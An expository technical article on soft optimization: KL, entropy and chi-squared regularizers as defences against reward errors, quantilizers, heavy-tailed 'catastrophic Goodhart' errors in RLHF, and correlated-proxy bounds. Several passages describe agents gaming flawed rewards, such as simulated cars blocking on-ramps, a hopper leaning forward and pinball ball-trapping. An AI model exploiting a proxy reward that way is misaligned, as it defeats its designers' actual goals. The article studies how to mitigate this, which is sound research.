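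As β grows, the cap on each loss shrinks to zero. In the limit, the adversary can only raise rewards, so the agent maximizes r. As β goes to zero, exp(βΔr) is close to 1 + βΔr, so the constraint becomes E_π0[Δr] ≤ 0. The adversary can then make any change that does not lower the reference policy's mean reward. It can make the reward of every other policy arbitrarily low, so the agent stays with π0. Between these limits, increasing β only removes perturbations from the set.

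The table shows the running example for three values of β. The last column gives the most that either action could lose, and the two columns before it show what the adversary does against the best policy.

| β | Probability of the risky action | Value V | Change to the risky reward | Change to the safe reward | Largest possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.512 | −0.488 | +0.512 | 6.93 |
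| 1 | 0.731 | 1.620 | −0.380 | +0.620 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 1.931 | −0.069 | +0.931 | 0.069 |

At β = 0.1 the adversary could distort the rewards a great deal, but it distorts them only a little because the policy is so close to the reference that there is almost nothing to exploit. If the agent always took the risky action instead, its objective would drop to 2 − 6.93 = −4.93.

### Why the actions end up worth the same

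After the adversary's changes, the risky action is worth 2 − 0.380 = 1.620 and the safe one is worth 1 + 0.620 = 1.620, so both equal V. Ortega and Lee prove that r(a) − Δr(a) is always the same for every action when the agent plays its best policy.

The proof is by contradiction. The order of moves does not change the value of this game, so we can look for a pair of choices that are best responses to each other. Suppose one action were worth less than another after the perturbation. The agent would stop taking that action, so the adversary would gain nothing by lowering the action's reward. Since the adversary's penalty grows with the amount it subtracts from a reward, it would instead keep raising the reward of that action. The action would then be worth more than the others, which contradicts the assumption.

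We can also see it by letting the adversary move first. It wants the best available action to be worth as little as possible. If it could bring every perturbed reward below some number c, then Δr(a) would exceed r(a) − c for every action, and

1 ≥ E_π0[exp(βΔr)] > exp(−βc) E_π0[exp(βr)].

Rearranging gives c > V. The adversary therefore cannot push the best action below V, and can bring it down to V only by making all the actions equal.

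In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. A player who randomizes in a Nash equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions it mixes. Any policy would earn 1.620 if the perturbed rewards stayed fixed, but the agent still needs the exact probability of 0.731 because the adversary would change the perturbation if the agent changed its policy. For the uniform policy, the worst perturbation is zero, so the actions are worth 1 and 2 again. Brekelmans and colleagues plot a suboptimal policy and also find that the perturbed rewards differ between actions.

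In each game, the player who chooses a probability distribution under a KL penalty ends up indifferent between the points it can move probability to. In the belief adversary's game, that player was the adversary, and the points were outcomes.

As in that game, randomizing helps only if the opponent has to move before the draw. If the reward adversary could move after the draw, it would cut the reward of whichever action was drawn by the full 0.693, and the agent would then take the risky action every time and receive 1.31.

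### What the guarantee covers

Since J(π) is the minimum over the set, every policy π and every reward r' = r − Δr in the set satisfy

E_π[r'] ≥ J(π).

The soft optimizer at β = 1 therefore earns at least 1.620 under every reward in the set, and exactly 1.620 under the worst one. The uniform policy guarantees only 1.5 and the plain maximizer 1.31, so the soft policy has the best guarantee of all. Brekelmans and colleagues call this a form of zero-shot generalization, because the agent needs no retraining when the reward changes.

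The guarantee is exact, but it does not cover the kind of error a designer usually has in mind. In the earlier case, the outcome scored at 4 is really worth 1.5, so the risky action's true mean is 0.75. The perturbation is 1.25 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, and its exponential average under π0 is 2.25, well above the limit of 1. The soft policy earns only 0.817, about half the guaranteed 1.620. Changing β would not bring this error into the set. A reward that overstates the value of some of the reference policy's actions and is correct about the others violates the constraint at every β, because it understates no action to offset the overstatement.

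A weaker bound still applies. Let

c = (1/β) log E_π0[exp(βΔr)].

Subtracting c from every Δr(a) puts the perturbation inside the set, so E_π[r'] ≥ J(π) − c for any reward error. Here c is 0.809, and the bound of 0.811 is only slightly below the 0.817 that the policy earns. c depends on the size of the error and on how often the reference policy π0 takes the affected actions. If β = 1 and π0 takes an action one time in a thousand, overstating that action's reward by 5 lowers the guarantee by 0.14, and overstating it by 10 lowers the guarantee by 3.1.

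The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent earns more than it would with another policy. In the same case, the uniform policy earns 0.875, so the agent would have done better not to optimize. This can also happen with rewards inside the set. The constraint allows the adversary to subtract 0.6 from the risky action's reward if it adds 1.727 to the safe action's, which makes the rewards 1.4 and 2.727. The soft policy then earns 1.757, which is more than the guaranteed 1.620, but the uniform policy earns 2.063 and always taking the safe action earns 2.727.

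The theorem also doesn't determine which β to use. With a smaller β, the guarantee covers more rewards, but the guaranteed value is lower. The effect of a given β, like that of a given θ, also depends on the units of the reward, so if we double all the rewards, we have to halve β to get the same policy.

### Sequential problems

When the agent acts many times, it can pay the KL penalty at every step. Write Q(s,a) for the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state,

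Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s').

The soft optimizer's value function then satisfies

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a π0(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)).

The soft optimizer's equation takes the logarithm of an exponential average over actions. It takes an ordinary average over next states, because the soft optimizer treats P as correct. The multiplier agent doubts P, so its equation takes the logarithm of an exponential average over next states.

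The adversary faces the same constraint as before, once for each state. Against the best policy it subtracts

Δr(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

which reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage of the action: how much better it is than the value of the state. The adversary changes only the immediate reward, but the amount reflects everything that the action leads to later.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world, where the agent gets +5 for picking up a pill and −1 for stepping in water, with a discount factor of 0.99. They trained policies at three strengths of regularization with a uniform reference policy, and plotted the worst-case perturbation for every state and action. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right, which is the obvious choice, and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. With strong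 regularization, the perturbations are large, the agent spreads its moves widely and the value of its objective is low. With weak regularization, the agent behaves almost deterministically and the adversary can do little. The perturbed rewards left the agent indifferent between moves in every state, which confirmed that each policy was optimal for its objective. The grid world illustrates the mathematics well, but it does not test whether real mistakes in a reward look like these perturbations. A designer would rarely overrate the goal while underrating the water beside it.

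### An adversary for every concave objective

KL divergence is not special in producing an adversary. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a much more general theorem. Let μ(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Expected reward is linear in μ. For any objective R(μ) that is concave and satisfies a continuity condition,

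max over μ of R(μ) = min over r' of { best(r') + (−R)*(−r') },

where best(r') is the highest expected reward that any policy can get under r', the star marks the convex conjugate, and μ ranges over the distributions that some policy can produce. The adversary picks a reward that leaves even the best policy with little, and pays the conjugate term for it.

The proof uses the same idea as the one-step case. It writes R as a minimum over linear functions, which act as rewards, and then a minimax theorem allows the adversary to move first. For the penalty in soft actor-critic, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards random behaviour, the adversary's price is 1/β times

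max over s of { E_π0[exp(βΔr(s,·))] − 1 },

with a uniform π0. This is zero or less exactly when the earlier constraint holds in every state, so the feasible set consists of the perturbations for which the adversary pays nothing.

Husain and colleagues also work out what the worst-case reward looks like. Under a condition that the KL penalty meets, it has the form

r'(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s').

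They point out that this reward reflects the dynamics of the environment even if the original reward did not. The formula follows from the agent's indifference between actions. If every action in state s has the same value V(s), the immediate reward must equal V(s) minus the expected discounted value of the next state. The adversary needs P to compute its perturbation, but it doesn't change P.

They also prove that the regularized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward, in the ordinary sense of maximizing expected reward. They find this striking, since someone may have chosen R for entirely different reasons. But with the KL penalty, this optimality doesn't single out the soft policy if π0 gives every action some probability. The worst-case reward then makes all actions equally good in every state, so every policy is optimal for it, including the reference policy and the plain maximizer.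 The soft policy differs from the others in that its minimum expected reward over the whole set of rewards is the highest.

The theorem is so general that the existence of an adversary is weak evidence that an objective addresses doubt about rewards. R can be the entropy of the states that an agent visits, with no reward at all, or a measure of how closely the agent imitates an expert, and these objectives have reward adversaries too. We have to look at which perturbations the adversary may make, and even the set of allowed perturbations is not unique. Brekelmans and colleagues note that Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) get the same penalized objective from a smaller set with a different shape.

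### Entropy or divergence

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms have no explicit reference policy. Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward plus a multiple of the policy's entropy, H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), which is high when the policy is spread out. With n actions and a uniform π0,

KL(π||π0) = log n − H(π).

The entropy objective therefore equals the KL objective plus the constant (log n)/β, so both have the same best policy. Two groups of researchers still drew different conclusions about its robustness.

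Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the MaxEnt objective equals the worst-case expected reward over a set of reward functions. (A second theorem, on changed dynamics, requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward.) In one example, an agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1, the same means as in the running example. They plot the robust set as a curve and the training reward as a point away from it, so in this picture the training reward is not among the many rewards that the entropy bonus protects the agent against.

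Brekelmans and colleagues trace this to the missing reference policy. Without π0, the constraint is

Σ_a exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1.

The training reward has Δr = 0 for both actions, so without the weights the left side is 2 and the constraint fails. Restoring the weights π0(a) = 1/2 makes the left side 1, so the reward is in the set.

At β = 1, the entropy objective of the soft policy is 1.731 + 0.582 = 2.313, which exceeds the better action's reward of 2, so no policy could achieve it under the training reward alone. Subtracting the worst-case perturbation, Δr(a) = log π(a), adds 0.313 to the risky reward and 1.313 to the safe one. As Brekelmans and colleagues observe, an entropy-regularized policy is then "robust" only to reward increases, which is not what people usually want from robustness.

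A second disagreement is about the effect of stronger regularization. Brekelmans and colleagues report that an appendix by Eysenbach and Levine uses the constraint without π0 to argue that more regularization may make a policy less robust. Under that constraint, in the two-action case, an adversary that changes both rewards equally has to raise them by at least (log 2)/β, which is 0.693 at β = 1 and 6.93 at β = 0.1. The set of rewards the adversary can choose therefore moves further from the training reward as β falls and regularization gets stronger. With π0 in the constraint, the set always contains the training reward and grows as β falls.

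Both sides are mathematically correct. The entropy set is the KL set with (log n)/β added to every reward, and its guarantee is higher by the same amount, so the two guarantees are equivalent. They differ only in the level of reward that counts as success. The KL version is more useful because it guarantees values that the agent can reach under the reward it trained on, and it makes explicit which policy the agent trusts. The entropy version implicitly uses a uniform reference policy.

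The experimental evidence on rewards is thin. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four simulated control tasks and evaluated each under its own worst-case reward, r(s,a) − log π(a|s). MaxEnt training did well, while a standard algorithm and one trained against adversarial rewards did not. But the average of −log π under π is the entropy of π, so the test score is expected reward plus entropy, which MaxEnt training maximizes and the standard algorithm does not. The result shows that the optimization worked, but showing that the policies tolerate reward errors would require testing them on rewards with independently chosen errors.

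### An agent that is unsure of its own utility

Economists reached the reward adversary from a different starting point. People often choose differently when they face the same options twice, and a theory with a fixed best option cannot account for that. One remedy is perturbed utility, in which the agent chooses probabilities p(x) to maximize

Σ_x [ u(x) p(x) − c(p(x)) ],

where c is a convex cost function. If c(p) = (1/β) p log p, this is the entropy objective, and the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(βu(x)), a pattern that economists call logit choice.

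Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, prove that this agent is equivalent to one that doubts its own utility. (Strzalecki is also the economist who axiomatized multiplier preferences.) The second agent receives u(x) + ε(x) from option x. It knows u(x), but ε(x) is an uncertain shock to its taste. It evaluates a set of choice probabilities by

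min over ε of { Σ_x p(x) [u(x) + ε(x)] + Σ_x φ(ε(x)) },

where φ is the price that a malevolent Nature pays for each shock. Every cost function c has a matching φ, and the two are convex conjugates up to a change of sign. For logit choice, φ(ε) = (1/β) exp(−βε), and Nature's best shock is −(1/β) log p(x). This is the worst-case perturbation of the entropy objective, and since log p(x) is never positive, Nature only ever adds utility. It adds most to the options that the agent is least likely to choose, so Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that we can also read the objective as a wish to avoid regret.

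Fudenberg and colleagues build the model on the variational preferences of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, a class that includes multiplier preferences, and present it as a generalization of Hansen and Sargent's idea of robustness to misspecification. In this broad sense, a soft optimizer is averse to ambiguity. But they explicitly distinguish their model from that of Maccheroni and colleagues, in which the agent is unsure of the probabilities of states that an observer can describe. In their own model, the states are subjective, namely the possible values of ε, and the observer sees only which options the agent picks.

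As with multiplier preferences, a property of the agent's choices distinguishes the KL penalty from other cost functions. Within this class, given a sufficiently rich set of menus, logit choice is the only kind for which the ratio of two options' probabilities never depends on which other options are available. R. Duncan Luce proposed this condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, in 1959. In the running example, the agent takes the risky action e times as often as the safe one. If we add a third action with a reward of 0 and keep the reference policy uniform, the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the first is still e times the second.

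Choices that fit this pattern do not show that the agent has doubts. Logit choice also arises if an agent always takes the option with the highest utility but its utilities vary randomly between occasions, provided the random shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. That agent knows what it wants each time and never randomizes on purpose. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a third reading, in which the agent must make an effort to avoid mistakes. This resembles Ortega and Lee's interpretation of the penalty as effort.

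There is some evidence that people randomize deliberately. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), who offered people the same menu several times in a row and told them beforehand that it would repeat. A large majority switched between options, mostly on questions with no clearly better answer, and typically explained that they did not know which option was best. In addition, 29% of the subjects paid to have a coin flipped for them, which doubt about the better option can explain more easily than fluctuating tastes can.

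When a soft optimizer's reference policy is unknown, an observer also can't tell a high reward from a high reference probability, because the policy depends on π0 and r only through log π0(a) + βr(a). At β = 1, an agent with rewards of 1 and 2 and a uniform reference policy takes the risky action with probability 0.731. So does an agent that values both actions equally and whose reference policy takes the risky one 73.1% of the time. Choice data therefore can't show whether the adversary changes the rewards, even though it changes both of the first agent's rewards and neither of the second's.

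## Quantilizers and other penalties: which reward errors each covers

The KL penalty covers a reward that overstates the value of some of the reference policy's actions only if the reward also understates the value of others. Many designers worry about a simpler mistake, in which the reward leaves out some harm and makes certain actions look better than they are. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 to address this kind of mistake. A quantilizer ranks actions by reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together have probability q under the reference policy π0, and samples from π0 restricted to those actions. (This q is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the world model q(s|a).) At q = 1 the quantilizer copies the reference policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it takes only the highest-reward action that π0 ever takes.

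### An adversary with a budget for hidden costs

Suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0, so that its true value is r(a) − c(a). The designer doesn't know the costs but believes that they average at most C under the reference policy, perhaps because π0 imitates people who seldom do much harm. For any policy π that takes only actions π0 sometimes takes,

E_π[c] = Σ_a π0(a) c(a) · π(a)/π0(a) ≤ C · max over a of π(a)/π0(a).

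An adversary can reach this bound by putting the whole cost on the action with the largest ratio. If no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under π0, the expected cost is at most C/q. The quantilizer earns the highest expected reward under this cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose π0 chooses with equal probability among 100 actions, with rewards of 1, 2 and so on up to 100, and let C = 1. The adversary then has a total cost of 100 to distribute. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one of the top ten actions at random, for an average reward of 95.5. In the worst case, the adversary puts all the cost on those ten, which lowers the average by 10, to 85.5. A maximizer always takes the last action, so the adversary puts the full 100 there and reduces the reward to 0. The reference policy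 guarantees a reward of 49.5. The best guarantee is 86.4, at q = 0.14. If C is above 49.5, copying the reference policy gives the best guarantee.

This adversary changes rewards but not the world model, so it could lower even the safe action's reward in the running example. It also covers the error that was outside the KL adversary's set at every β, in which only the risky action's reward was too high, by 1.25. For that error, the average hidden cost under the uniform policy is 0.625. An agent that plans for C = 0.625 follows the uniform policy, which guarantees 0.875, more than the soft policy earned.

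### When the reward can also be too low

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that hidden effects are never good. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption and defines a "robust reward problem". The agent knows an explicit reward, but its performance is the sum of that reward and an unknown implicit reward, which can be positive or negative. Human demonstrations serve as the reference policy, and the implicit reward is assumed to average at least −C under them. The rationale is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will usually get it right when demonstrating the task. The best strategy depends on how positive and how negative the implicit reward can be.

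If the reward error can add at most b to any action's reward but subtract any amount, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee. That guarantee is its explicit reward minus C/q minus b(1 − q)/q. The last term arises because hidden gains on actions the quantilizer no longer takes allow larger losses on those it does take. With b = 1 in the example above, the guarantee of the q = 0.1 quantilizer falls from 85.5 to 76.5.

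If the implicit reward can subtract at most b but add any amount, either plain maximization or pure imitation has the best guarantee. With b = 20, the maximizer is guaranteed at least 80, while the q = 0.1 quantilizer is guaranteed only 75.5.

If reward errors have no limit in either direction, only imitating the demonstrators has any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. The adversary can subtract a huge amount from the first action's reward and add enough to the second's to keep the demonstrators' average reward unchanged.

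Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In Mountain Car, the agent was supposed to drive over a hill quickly, but its reward was its displacement to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to travel forward without falling, but its reward was how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, which left out a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, a known trick for scoring indefinitely. The quantilizers imitated the best-scoring fraction of 901 recorded games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball.

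In all three tasks, reinforcement learning on the explicit reward exploited the flaw and performed badly, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation of all the games in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions, so the results don't follow the theory closely. Carey notes that in practice a quantilizer has only samples from the reference policy and only approximates the policy it should follow. One percent of 380 games is about four, which is very little to learn from. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in 2024, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

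### Quantilizing a sequence of actions

Capping each action separately is a weak restriction when the agent acts many times. If each of ten actions can be twice as likely as under the reference policy, a whole sequence can be 1,024 times as likely. Vanessa Kosoy therefore attached the hidden costs to states and applied the budget to their discounted average along the reference policy's path. Let μ_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s, and μ_0(s) the reference policy's share. The agent then maximizes

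E_μπ[r(s)] − C · max over s of μ_π(s)/μ_0(s).

In a one-step problem, the agent can choose any distribution over actions, so the solution is to sample from a top fraction of them. In a sequential problem, the transition probabilities limit how the agent can divide its time among states, so this simple description no longer applies. But Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that a linear program finds the best policy exactly in polynomial time. Each of the adversary's extreme strategies puts the whole cost on a single state, so the program needs only one inequality for each state that the reference policy visits. The program also requires the transition probabilities and assumes they are correct.

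### Three budgets compared

The chi-squared divergence is another measure of how far a policy departs from the reference policy:

χ²(π||π0) = E_π0[(π/π0 − 1)²].

To find its adversary, let Δr(a) be the amount by which the reward overstates action a, and suppose that Δr has a mean of at most zero and a variance of at most σ² under π0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[Δr] ≤ E_π0[(π/π0 − 1) Δr] ≤ σ √χ²(π||π0).

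The adversary reaches this bound by making Δr proportional to π/π0 − 1. A penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence therefore corresponds to a limit on the variance of the reward error. For the quantilizer, the limit is on the mean cost, and for the KL penalty, it is on E_π0[exp(βΔr)].

These budgets differ most for rare actions. The table shows how much each budget allows a single action's reward to be overstated, with C, σ and β all set to 1.

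| Limit on the policy | Budget on the reward error under π0 | Action taken 1 time in 100 | Action taken 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Exponential average at most 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Root chi-squared penalty | Variance at most 1, mean at most 0 | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Cap on π/π0 (quantilizer) | Mean at most 1, no understatements | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The KL penalty does not cover any large overstatement of a rare action's reward, even if the action is so rare that the average error is tiny. The chi-squared penalty covers much larger errors, but not those whose variance is too high. The quantilizer covers errors of any size as long as the average error stays within its limit, but its bound fails if the reward also leaves out benefits of ordinary actions that the quantilizer stops taking.

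Covering more reward errors weakens the guarantee on expected loss. For the policy that picks among the top ten of 100 actions, the worst expected loss is 2.3 under the KL budget, 3 under the chi-squared budget and 10 under the quantilizer's budget.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. If a reward error Δr is heavy-tailed under π0, E_π0[exp(βΔr)] is infinite for every β > 0. The error is then outside the KL adversary's set however strong the penalty is. The weaker bound for errors outside the set also gives no guarantee, because its correction term is the logarithm of this infinite expectation.

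Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can exploit heavy-tailed reward errors even when its KL divergence from the base policy is small. For any heavy-tailed distribution and any KL limit above zero, some other distribution within that limit has a mean as high as we like. The proof moves a small probability c/t onto values above a high threshold t. This raises the mean by at least about c, while the KL divergence is about (c/t) log(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so for any fixed c the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

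For example, suppose the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1, so the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Moving a probability of one in ten thousand to values above a million raises the mean by 150, and the KL divergence is 0.003. The same KL divergence can raise the mean of a standard normal distribution by at most 0.08. If we limited the chi-squared divergence to 0.003 instead, the heavy-tailed mean could rise by at most 0.05.

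Kwa and colleagues apply the result to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgments. They treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and utility is not, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward but close to the same utility as the original model, with almost no KL divergence from it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

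If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This is because the soft optimizer multiplies each probability by exp(β × utility) × exp(β × error), and when utility and error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of utility. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that the result can fail under a natural weaker assumption. In their counterexample, utility is normally distributed, and the error averages zero at every level of utility but is noisy only when utility is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then selects for noise, and average utility returns to zero.

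Quantilizing has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues study an agent that, like a quantilizer, samples from π0 among outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. The C/q bound still holds, but C/q grows faster than the proxy reward as q shrinks, so the guarantee becomes useless.

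Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is mild evidence that these models are safe from the worst case, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but does not prove them. Other researchers have seen utility fall as optimization of a reward model continues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in such models depend on utility, a problem that light tails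 would not fix.

A designer can also rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range. But in a task such as trading stocks, very large gains and losses are real, and clipping the reward would remove the agent's incentive to account for their full size.

### The case for chi-squared penalties

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume, based on how designers choose rewards, that the proxy reward has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But optimizing it taught the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster.

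If we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base-policy means, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with variance 1 − ρ². This is a second-moment budget, so the chi-squared bound applies:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ].

The divergence here compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing action probabilities state by state is not enough. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time had action probabilities close to the base policy's but led to dangerous glucose levels.

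Experiments in five environments compared the penalties, each at its best weight. In the diabetes task, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty reduced it to −599. A KL penalty on action probabilities gave −73.4, while penalties on state-action visits gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared, so most of the improvement came from comparing visits instead of action probabilities. In RLHF, where the two comparisons are equivalent, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, but the KL score varied by 0.27 across random seeds. In a pandemic simulation, the best result used KL. The chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of weights, which is useful because a designer who can't observe the true reward can't use it to tune the weight.

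Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let an adversary pick the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and solved for it exactly. With the same units, the worst true gain is

ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

The last term is smaller than before because the adversary's error must be uncorrelated with the proxy, so the adversary can't exploit the part of the policy change that follows the proxy. In the 100-action example, the top-ten policy has a proxy gain of 1.56 standard deviations and a χ² of 9. At ρ = 0.9, the formula guarantees a true gain of 0.29, compared with 0.28 under the earlier bound. At ρ = 0.5, it allows a loss of up to 1.44, compared with 2.08 under the earlier bound. A moderate correlation therefore doesn't justify optimizing this hard under either formula.

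Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in all five environments. This is unsurprising, because only their method trains on the worst case. They also report a higher average and lower variance across a range of correlations, which is stronger evidence.

A separate argument for chi-squared comes from statistics. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) consider a reward model learned from a fixed set of human comparisons between responses drawn from π0. Such data can make the model's mean squared error small under π0. If that error is e², the expected error under another policy π is at most e√(1 + χ²), again by Cauchy–Schwarz. 1 + χ² measures how well the data cover π, and it is 10 for the top-ten policy.

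Huang and colleagues use this to modify Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version changes one function in the objective and combines chi-squared with KL. They prove that the amount of data this version needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For methods with only a KL penalty, the known guarantees require good coverage of every policy the model could learn. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard formula based on a bounded true reward, so it covers errors from too little data but not judgments that are systematically wrong.

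### The objection that every regularizer has an adversary

Participants in forum discussions of soft optimization have objected that almost any regularizer is optimal for some robust problem, so showing that one corresponds to an adversary proves little. The objection is correct, and Carey's result on imitation makes it stronger. Any policy, however foolish, can serve as the reference. If the adversary can make every change to the reward that doesn't lower the reference policy's average reward, then the reference is the only policy with any guarantee. Every policy is therefore the unique solution to some robust problem.

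The budgets are still worth comparing, because a designer can have evidence for one but not another. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 actions drawn from π0 and finds no overstated rewards, and suppose no reward can be overstated by more than 20. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of actions drawn from π0 have overstated rewards. The average overstatement is then at most 0.06, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses at most 0.6 to overstatement. But at β = 1, the exponential average could be as high as 1.5 million, which would lower the KL guarantee by 14.2. At β = 0.1, the guarantee falls by at most 0.19. The audit therefore supports using the quantilizer or a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1), but provides almost no support for a weak one (β = 1).

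## When a wrong world model can be rewritten as a wrong reward

So far we have compared budgets that limit errors in the reward, assuming that the agent's world model is correct. But an agent can also choose badly because its world model assigns the wrong probabilities to outcomes. If we could restate that mistake as an error in the reward, a soft optimizer might protect against it too. We can always do this when the agent acts only once. Restating a reward error as a world model error works only within limits, and when the agent acts many times, the reward error that stands in for a wrong world model depends on the policy.

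### Changing the odds in one step

Suppose an agent's world model for some action is q, the truth is p, and p gives no probability to outcomes that q rules out. Write m(s) = p(s)/q(s). This ratio averages 1 under q, so

E_p[u] = E_q[m u] = E_q[u] + Cov_q(m, u).

The wrong model therefore overstates the action's mean reward by

Δr = −Cov_q(m, u).

The overstatement is positive when the outcomes that the agent thinks too likely are also the ones with high rewards.

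In the running example, a biased coin yields the payoff of 4 one time in five, but the agent believes it is fair. The ratio m is 0.4 for the payoff of 4 and 1.6 for the payoff of 0. If the agent still believed the coin was fair but multiplied each payoff by m, it would score the outcomes at 1.6 and 0 and get the correct mean of 0.8. The covariance is −1.2, and Δr is 1.2.

Conversely, we can start from a reward perturbation and look for a belief p that produces it. Changing the probabilities can only move an action's mean reward between the lowest and highest rewards among the outcomes with positive probability under q, so such a p exists if and only if r(a) − Δr(a) lies in that range. The range is 0 to 4 for the risky action and the single point 1 for the safe action.

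The soft optimizer's reward adversary violates this condition in the running example. At β = 1, it makes both actions worth 1.620. The risky action would have that mean if its coin yielded 4 with probability 0.405, but no change in the odds can raise the safe action's mean above 1, because it always pays 1. If the safe action instead paid 0 or 2 with equal probability, its mean would still be 1, but raising the probability of 2 to 0.81 would raise the mean to 1.620. Whether an error in beliefs can have the same effect as a reward error therefore depends on the spread of outcomes behind each mean, which does not appear in the soft optimizer's objective.

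Even when a wrong world model can be rewritten as a wrong reward, the belief adversary and the reward adversary have different limits. The smallest KL divergence from q that lowers an action's mean by a small amount Δ is about Δ²/(2 Var_q[u]), so the belief adversary needs less divergence to reduce the value of actions with widely spread outcomes. The reward adversary's limit depends on how often the reference policy π0 takes the action. For the belief adversary, the same reduction requires the same divergence whether π0 takes the action half the time or one time in a thousand, provided the outcomes have the same distribution.

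Beliefs can also link the values of actions that rewards leave separate. In the earlier example of two bets on one event, the first pays 4 if the event happens and the second pays 4 if it does not. If the agent gives the event a probability of 0.5 and the true probability is 0.2, the first bet is worth 1.2 less than the agent thinks and the second is worth 1.2 more. No change in the event's probability can lower the value of both bets, but a change in the reward can, for instance if the prize of 4 is worth less than the agent supposes.

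### State-dependent utility

The same algebra limits what we can learn about an agent from its choices. An agent with world model q and reward u assigns every action the same mean reward as an agent with world model p and reward uq/p, provided p and q rule out the same outcomes. For example, someone who thinks a coin is fair and scores the good outcome at 4 behaves exactly like someone who thinks the good outcome comes up one time in five and scores it at 10.

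Economists study this problem as state-dependent utility, and Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni, among others, worked out what further evidence could separate beliefs from values. The standard theories avoid the problem by assuming that a prize is equally valuable in every state. In *State-Dependent Utilities*, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane point out that the probabilities we infer then depend on which prizes we treat as constant in value.

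Suppose, for example, that a pound is worth one dollar in state A and two dollars in state B, and a person is indifferent between a bet that pays a pound in A and one that pays a pound in B. This indifference fits two accounts of the person's beliefs and values. If pounds have constant value to the person, then the person considers the two states equally likely. If dollars have constant value instead, the person is indifferent between one dollar in A and two dollars in B, and so gives A a probability of 2/3.

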